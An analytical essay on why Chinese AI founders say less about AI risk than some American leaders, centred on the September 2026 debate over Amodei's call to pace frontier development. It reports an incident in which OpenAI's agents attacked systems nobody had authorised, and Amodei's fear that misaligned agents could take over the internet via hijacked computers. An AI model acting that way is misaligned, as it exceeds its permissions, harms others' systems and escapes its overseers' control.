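If being behind makes company leaders quiet about AI risk, it should do so in Paris and California too. Mistral fits this pattern. Its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, scored about 147. Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed talk of extinction for years. Meta also trailed the leading laboratories in 2023 and 2024, when Zuckerberg and his colleagues were playing down extreme risks.

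Meta has since given catastrophic risk more attention, and Tom's Hardware now ranks the company above every Chinese developer. This fits the catch-up argument, which implies that companies pay more attention to risk as they move up the field. But Yann LeCun's departure and Alexandr Wang's arrival could also explain the change.

Musk doesn't fit the simple argument, because he kept warning about AI while xAI, a latecomer, was catching up. The open letter he signed in March 2023 called for a pause that would have stopped OpenAI from moving ahead while letting others reach its level, like the slowdown in the example that binds only the leader. But he had already been warning for years and may well have signed out of conviction. By July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's index, but Musk didn't noticeably change what he said about the danger.

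People in equally strong positions also say different things about AI risk, as Hassabis and Sundar Pichai do at Google. Jensen Huang, whose company dominates the market for AI chips, is among the least worried AI leaders.

Mistral, Meta and the Chinese developers have also all released open-weight models. Any of them might play down risk to protect that business rather than because they are behind. A company that trails but keeps its models closed would be a useful test. xAI came closest to that for much of this period, and its founder was one of the most outspoken people on AI risk.

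### When the gap narrows or widens

Chinese warnings have grown somewhat stronger as Chinese models have come closer to American ones. Xiaomeng Lu links the two trends in officials' statements. Examples from companies include Chen Deli's speech in November 2025 and Tang's remarks a year later. But the pattern fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right. Under the catch-up argument, a company close to the front should speak more freely because it has less to lose from a slowdown that locks in the current ranking. But its founder might also speak more freely because its models are more capable, which gives more reason to believe they could be dangerous.

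The wider gap of late 2026 offers a better test, because Chinese companies may be falling further behind the Americans while their own models continue to improve. We would expect founders to say less about AI risk if they are responding to their relative position, and more if they are responding to what their own models can do.

Zhipu is a useful case because it has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. By early November, the press had reported Tang's remarks about self-improving AI, and American developers had already begun making their models harder to copy. This slightly favors the belief explanation, but evidence from one founder over a few weeks is not enough to settle the question.

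### What the companies are trying to sell

Chan has also described a difference in aims. In *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), a podcast from Brookings, the Washington think tank where he works, he said that people in China were "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". They take AI very seriously as a tool for factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, but AGI is not the overriding goal for most founders. His colleague David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama administration, said that American laboratories were pursuing AGI while China was focused on applying AI.

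The business-focus explanation doesn't require founders to hide anything or to have a firm view about when takeoff will come. Low revenue makes it harder for their companies to focus on anything other than paying customers. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

A company's purpose also predicts its leader's tone fairly well in the West, and seems to predict it better than how far ahead or behind the company is. Microsoft and Nvidia make their money from software, cloud services and chips, and their leaders have mostly been reassuring about AI risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI set out to build AGI, and all four have leaders who warn about it. Mensch says he doesn't believe in AGI and sells models to businesses.

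Among Chinese developers, how far behind a company is predicts very little about how much its leaders say about risk. All the main developers are behind the Americans, yet Zhipu's leaders have said much more about risk than those of Alibaba or Tencent. Zhipu isn't the closest to the frontier either, since Moonshot has the highest-scoring Chinese model. Different goals explain part of the gap, because Zhipu is committed to AGI while Alibaba and Tencent have large businesses to run. But they don't explain why DeepSeek's Liang, who is at least as committed to AGI as Zhipu's Tang, says far less about what could go wrong.

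Chinese companies' focus on business may itself be partly a result of being behind. Lin's team used most of its computing power to serve customers because it had so little, and he contrasted this with OpenAI, which could put a huge share of its own into research on next-generation models. If Chinese companies could buy all the chips they wanted and still used most of them to serve customers, their focus on business would look more like a preference.

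Yang Zhilin of Moonshot doesn't fit either explanation well. His company pursues AGI and has come closer to the Americans than any other in China, but he hasn't issued warnings like Tang's. At the January summit he quoted an exchange in which he asked Kimi, his company's chatbot, why people should continue developing AGI. Kimi answered that giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that people couldn't let fear stop progress. Yang evidently knew that people fear AGI, and he presented that fear as something to overcome. This view is convenient for a founder trying to catch up, but he may also sincerely believe it.

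## The September 2026 call for a slowdown and China's reply

For two weeks in September 2026, company heads, officials and newspapers in both countries responded to the same warning, so their reactions are easier to compare than speeches from different years and occasions.

The call for a slowdown began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). The post had 172 million views. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

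Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press to sound sensible. If he is right, some American executives understate their fears in public too, so a gap between private and public talk isn't unique to China.

The US government was already citing China as its reason not to slow down. Center for American Progress (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying at a public event on the day Coxon resigned that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

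### What Amodei asked for

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later, on Saturday 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had made progress much faster since about the summer. The second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

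He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of that time. He thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had.

| Who would act | What Amodei asked for |
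|---|---|
| Anthropic and other frontier developers | permanent, employee-like access for outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to give whatever others did |
| Companies in democratic countries, with government help | common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress |
| The US and other democratic governments | coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible, with attention to the difficulty of checking compliance |
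| The US government | keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and stopping smuggling, theft of models and unauthorised distillation |

The measures in the last row come from summaries of the essay in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

Amodei wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he did not offer to relax the chip controls in exchange. In a second essay in November, he summarised this part of the plan as pursuing coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

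Falcucci notes in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that Amodei mentioned the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons. The talks show that enemies can agree on limits, but the two countries had roughly equal arsenals when they negotiated, whereas Amodei wanted the democracies to keep as large a lead as they could.

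### Support and dissent in the United States

Musk replied "Dario is right" within about an hour. Early that afternoon, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI too. In the evening, Hassabis wrote that the essay's direction was right but the details needed work. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

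President Trump rejected the proposal. On Sunday he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On Monday he called the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The same day he telephoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who put him on speakerphone at a technology summit in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax. Zuckerberg also distanced himself from Amodei, and David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that suit it.

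The Americans disagreed about whether to slow down but hardly disagreed about China. NDTV observed that Trump and Amodei both wanted to stop China from catching up. Trump gave this as his reason for refusing a slowdown, while Amodei treated it as a limit on how much the democracies should slow. A reader in Beijing could therefore follow the debate without finding a prominent American politician or company head who would accept China catching up.

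### What Chinese officials and newspapers said

On Monday 14 September, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, answered a question about the claim in Amodei's essay that a Chinese lead would threaten the United States. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, in the translation in The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). He defended China but did not say that AI was safe. The new safety framework that Chinese regulators issued that month describes several of the dangers that worried Amodei.

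The commerce ministry was responding to a separate accusation. A few days before the essay, the FBI and two other US agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. The ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in the CAC's magazine on the same day as Amodei's essay, so it can't have been a reply. According to ChinaTalk, he put the regime's political security above everything else. He also accused "certain countries" of using their advantages in theory, models and computing power to hold others back through blacklists, technology controls and closed models. Chen and Amodei each warned that weekend that the other's country might misuse a lead in AI. Chen proposed developing AI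 in an orderly way and spreading its benefits, but he did not propose slowing down.

The state-run *Global Times* was harsher than the ministries. In an editorial on 13 September, it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for the AI industry. Some Western commentators, including Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributed the phrase to Xi Jinping, but it was the newspaper's. A follow-up story, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026), quoted an expert who called Amodei's language "hostile" and "groundless". A later *Global Times* article (2026) presented Trump, Amodei, Altman and Musk as parts of one American effort to contain China, which it called a "silent AI Cold War".

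One article in the newspaper, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), made a different complaint. It listed recent incidents and dangerous capabilities that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed, and treated them as real. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the newspaper that Washington's growing focus on containing China might push aside safety and long-term risks, a complaint that an American safety campaigner could also make.

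Chinese scholars who want cooperation were also critical. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS, who had argued for safety talks despite mutual distrust, linked Amodei's position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese open models, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV, that China wants political trust before it discusses sensitive technical subjects, and would like Washington to remove export controls and blacklists. Amodei, by contrast, wanted to talk about safety while keeping the controls.

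### What people in the companies said

Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent declined to comment to CNBC, while Ray Von of OpenPie, a much smaller company, called the American warnings exaggerated.

Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek posted his essay about living with superhuman AI the day after Amodei's appeared. He thought Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk calls the comparison abhorrent, but found readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supportive. Some thought Amodei's talk of danger was stale alarmism, and others called Anthropic "techno-fascist". DeepSeek neither backed Liu publicly nor asked him to take the post down.

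ChinaTalk explains the distrust differently for policy analysts and engineers. Analysts in Beijing use balance sheets and opinion polls to explain what American executives do, and tend to expect a coordinated plot. They often miss how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs and how much they quarrel among themselves. Engineers had thought of themselves as part of an international community with shared ambitions, and were angry to find that some Americans saw them as opponents in a new Cold War.

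At a conference in Seoul that summer, ChinaTalk's writer explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years. Amodei thinks democracy is better than authoritarianism and that AI will bring enormous power, so he wants democracies to have it first. The attendee found this almost too simple to believe and asked whether that was all.

### Whether the warning served American dominance

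Amodei's Chinese critics argue that he wants American companies to stay ahead, that a slowdown on his terms would keep them ahead, and that others would bear most of the burden. They conclude that the talk of danger is a cover for ambition.

Amodei's words support the first part. He wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An Anthropic policy paper about 2028 discusses how the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and adds that such a lead would help efforts, which Anthropic supports, to discuss safety with Chinese experts. Amodei had openly stated the aim of dominance, which *Global Times* called an "ulterior motive".

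He believes a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead more asserted than demonstrated. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would matter so little.

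The second part is also plausible, because Chinese companies would probably stay behind if China accepted limits on its pace while still short of chips and unable to learn from American models. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, told Global Times (*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, 2026) that the US AI leaders were trying to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers.

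The evidence is mixed on which companies strict rules would hurt. Liu Dian of Fudan University, like Arthur Mensch in France, complained that such rules suit the companies that can afford them. Audits and safety tests may well hurt start-ups, but limits on the rate of progress would affect the leading companies first, and Anthropic was the first to promise evaluators access. The reported demands on China did not include a ban on open-weight models. In July Amodei had said that he opposed selling chips to China but did not oppose open models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). A crackdown on distillation would still hurt some of the companies that release open models.

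*Global Times* also argued that Anthropic's behaviour did not match its message. The company was preparing to raise US$100 billion on the stock market, and Amodei published his essay the day after those plans became public. It had agreed to buy huge amounts of computing power, including about US$1.25 billion a month from SpaceX, and had not slowed its own work. The SpaceX contract is relevant to the support Amodei received because it makes Musk one of his main suppliers.

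These facts are awkward for Anthropic, but they don't show that Amodei was insincere. Someone who thinks a slowdown works only if everyone joins will keep going until the others agree, but so will someone with no intention of slowing down. Coxon's resignation that week is another possible explanation for the timing. OpenAI's position was also less convenient than the theory suggests. In an interview released the same day as the essay, Altman said the company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

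The newspaper was also selective in its evidence. It cited Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon as a sign of close ties to the security establishment, but didn't mention that the company had given up a Pentagon contract early in 2026.

The last part of the argument doesn't follow from the others, because a warning that suits a company can still be true. It makes sense to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the company. OpenAI had disclosed an embarrassing failure of its own, Chinese developers had written about milder misbehaviour in their models, and scientists with nothing to sell had been giving similar warnings for years. None of this proves Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months, which rests largely on his own judgement.

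The charge is stronger against Amodei's remedy than against his diagnosis. *America First*, by mtslive, suggests that the United States might be able to slow down alone, since no other country can build a frontier model. If so, a slowdown doesn't require holding China back, at least at first, and the reasons for holding it back are mainly military and political. Amodei appears to hold those reasons sincerely, but a Chinese founder has no cause to share them.

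### The price of agreeing

Musk could support Amodei with a three-word post, but a Chinese founder who posted the same words would have been endorsing an essay in which Amodei asked Washington to deny the founder's company chips and keep China behind. From 14 September, the founder would also have been siding with a man China's foreign ministry had just accused of fearmongering.

He might also have been siding with his accuser, Anthropic. That month the company said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. It also claimed that Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as its own. In July, Moonshot had denied that its latest model owed its performance to distillation.

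The accusations also caused trouble in China. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, The Information reported that Chinese regulators were investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over claims that they had sent sensitive data through Claude. Zhipu's shares fell by as much as 7.4 per cent and MiniMax's by 6.3 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms fall on report of DeepSeek, Moonshot probe*. One fund manager said investors feared tighter scrutiny from Beijing. Even founders who fully agreed with the warnings about loss of control therefore had reasons to wait before saying so.

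He could have accepted the warning and rejected the policy, as Xin Qiang more or less did. But that position takes a paragraph to state carefully, and a headline might have reduced it to "Chinese founder backs Anthropic". Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, made a related point about governments in a letter to The Straits Times, arguing that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after calling it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger", even if the assessment was right.

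Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, which asked more of developers than Amodei did but did not single out China as a threat. When an American broadcaster asked about Amodei's warning in September 2026, Zhipu would not comment. This suggests that the wording about China mattered, but the evidence is limited because signing a statement is different from answering a broadcaster, and Zhipu had become a listed company in the meantime.

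American executives took much less of a risk. Musk and Altman had backed a proposal that President Trump associated with a conspiracy. Twelve days after the essay, both were on the guest list for Trump's state dinner with Xi, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026).

### The summit and what followed

Trump and Xi met at the White House for about three hours on 24 September. Trump had written that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi repeated his message from Shanghai in July, saying both countries had the ability and responsibility to always keep AI under human control.

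Trump and Xi agreed on a channel through which each government can tell the other about AI incidents, and on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. The White House calls these the channel for "super intelligence" incidents and the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The agreement is therefore not evidence that either leader expects the superhuman systems that researchers mean by the term.

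Such a channel might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For instance, if one country's AI agents broke into the other's power grid, the first country's government could explain that nobody had ordered an attack. The channel doesn't limit what anyone may build, so both leaders could accept it without conceding anything to Amodei. He still applauded it in November.

The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, probably meaning the meeting Trump and Xi were expected to hold around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. By November it had also issued an accord that, according to Amodei, called for steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators. In his second essay, Amodei proposed legislation including speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states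 must not build AI first.

Restrictions on China tightened further on 19 November, when a US rule took effect that requires licences for Chinese companies that want large amounts of American computing power in data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that American developers' safeguards against distillation had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model, which might now slip into 2027. Moonshot expected that if it lost all its overseas computing power, the usual six months between its major releases would become a year or more.

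By December, Washington had done much of what Amodei wanted on chips and copying, while cooperation with Beijing had produced a hotline and a dialogue. The government had its own reasons for the new rule, and lawmakers and officials were already looking at this loophole in September. But Chinese founders who suspected that "safety" would mean fewer chips for them will probably feel they were right.

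### What the episode says about the seven explanations

Distrust of American motives is the best-supported explanation. The week of 8 September offers a rough test of whether a warning is received better when it comes from someone with no product or chip policy to defend. On 10 September a state news site relayed a *Global Times* report on Anthropic researchers' fears of extinction. Three days later the same newspaper called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook. Both texts concerned Anthropic and the danger of advanced AI. Amodei had added measures against China, but some of the difference might be due to his being a chief executive rather than an employee. The test also covers only a state newspaper, which may print an American's fears because they make American AI look reckless.

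Distrust explains the large companies' silence less well. A founder who thought Amodei was a hypocrite could have said so with official approval, as Von and Liu more or less did, yet the five companies CNBC approached said nothing. They may have feared American sanctions, which US officials were considering over distillation, or the attention of Chinese regulators. They may also not have wanted to discuss the subject with a foreign broadcaster. Fear of the consequences of speaking therefore probably played some part, though those consequences could have come from Washington as well as Beijing.

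The catch-up incentive would lead to the same behaviour, since Amodei was proposing the kind of slowdown that leaves a follower behind. American reactions do little to separate the two explanations. Meta and Musk's company were both trailing, but Meta's chief executive kept his distance from the proposal while Musk agreed at once. A founder who thought such matters were for the state to handle would also have stayed silent and left Xi to speak in Washington about human control.

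The episode is weakest as evidence of what founders believe. None of the heads of the five companies is on record answering Amodei's forecast with a later date, which would have supported the idea that they expect dangerous AI to take longer. Two weeks of argument over chips and national rivalry also cannot show whether culture or a focus on applications made the founders less alarmed to begin with. A better test would be a warning from a developer that does not support restrictions on China, or one from Beijing that Chinese companies could endorse without taking America's side. Tang Jie's remarks on self-improving AI that autumn came close to the second case, because Chinese officials had already said much the same.
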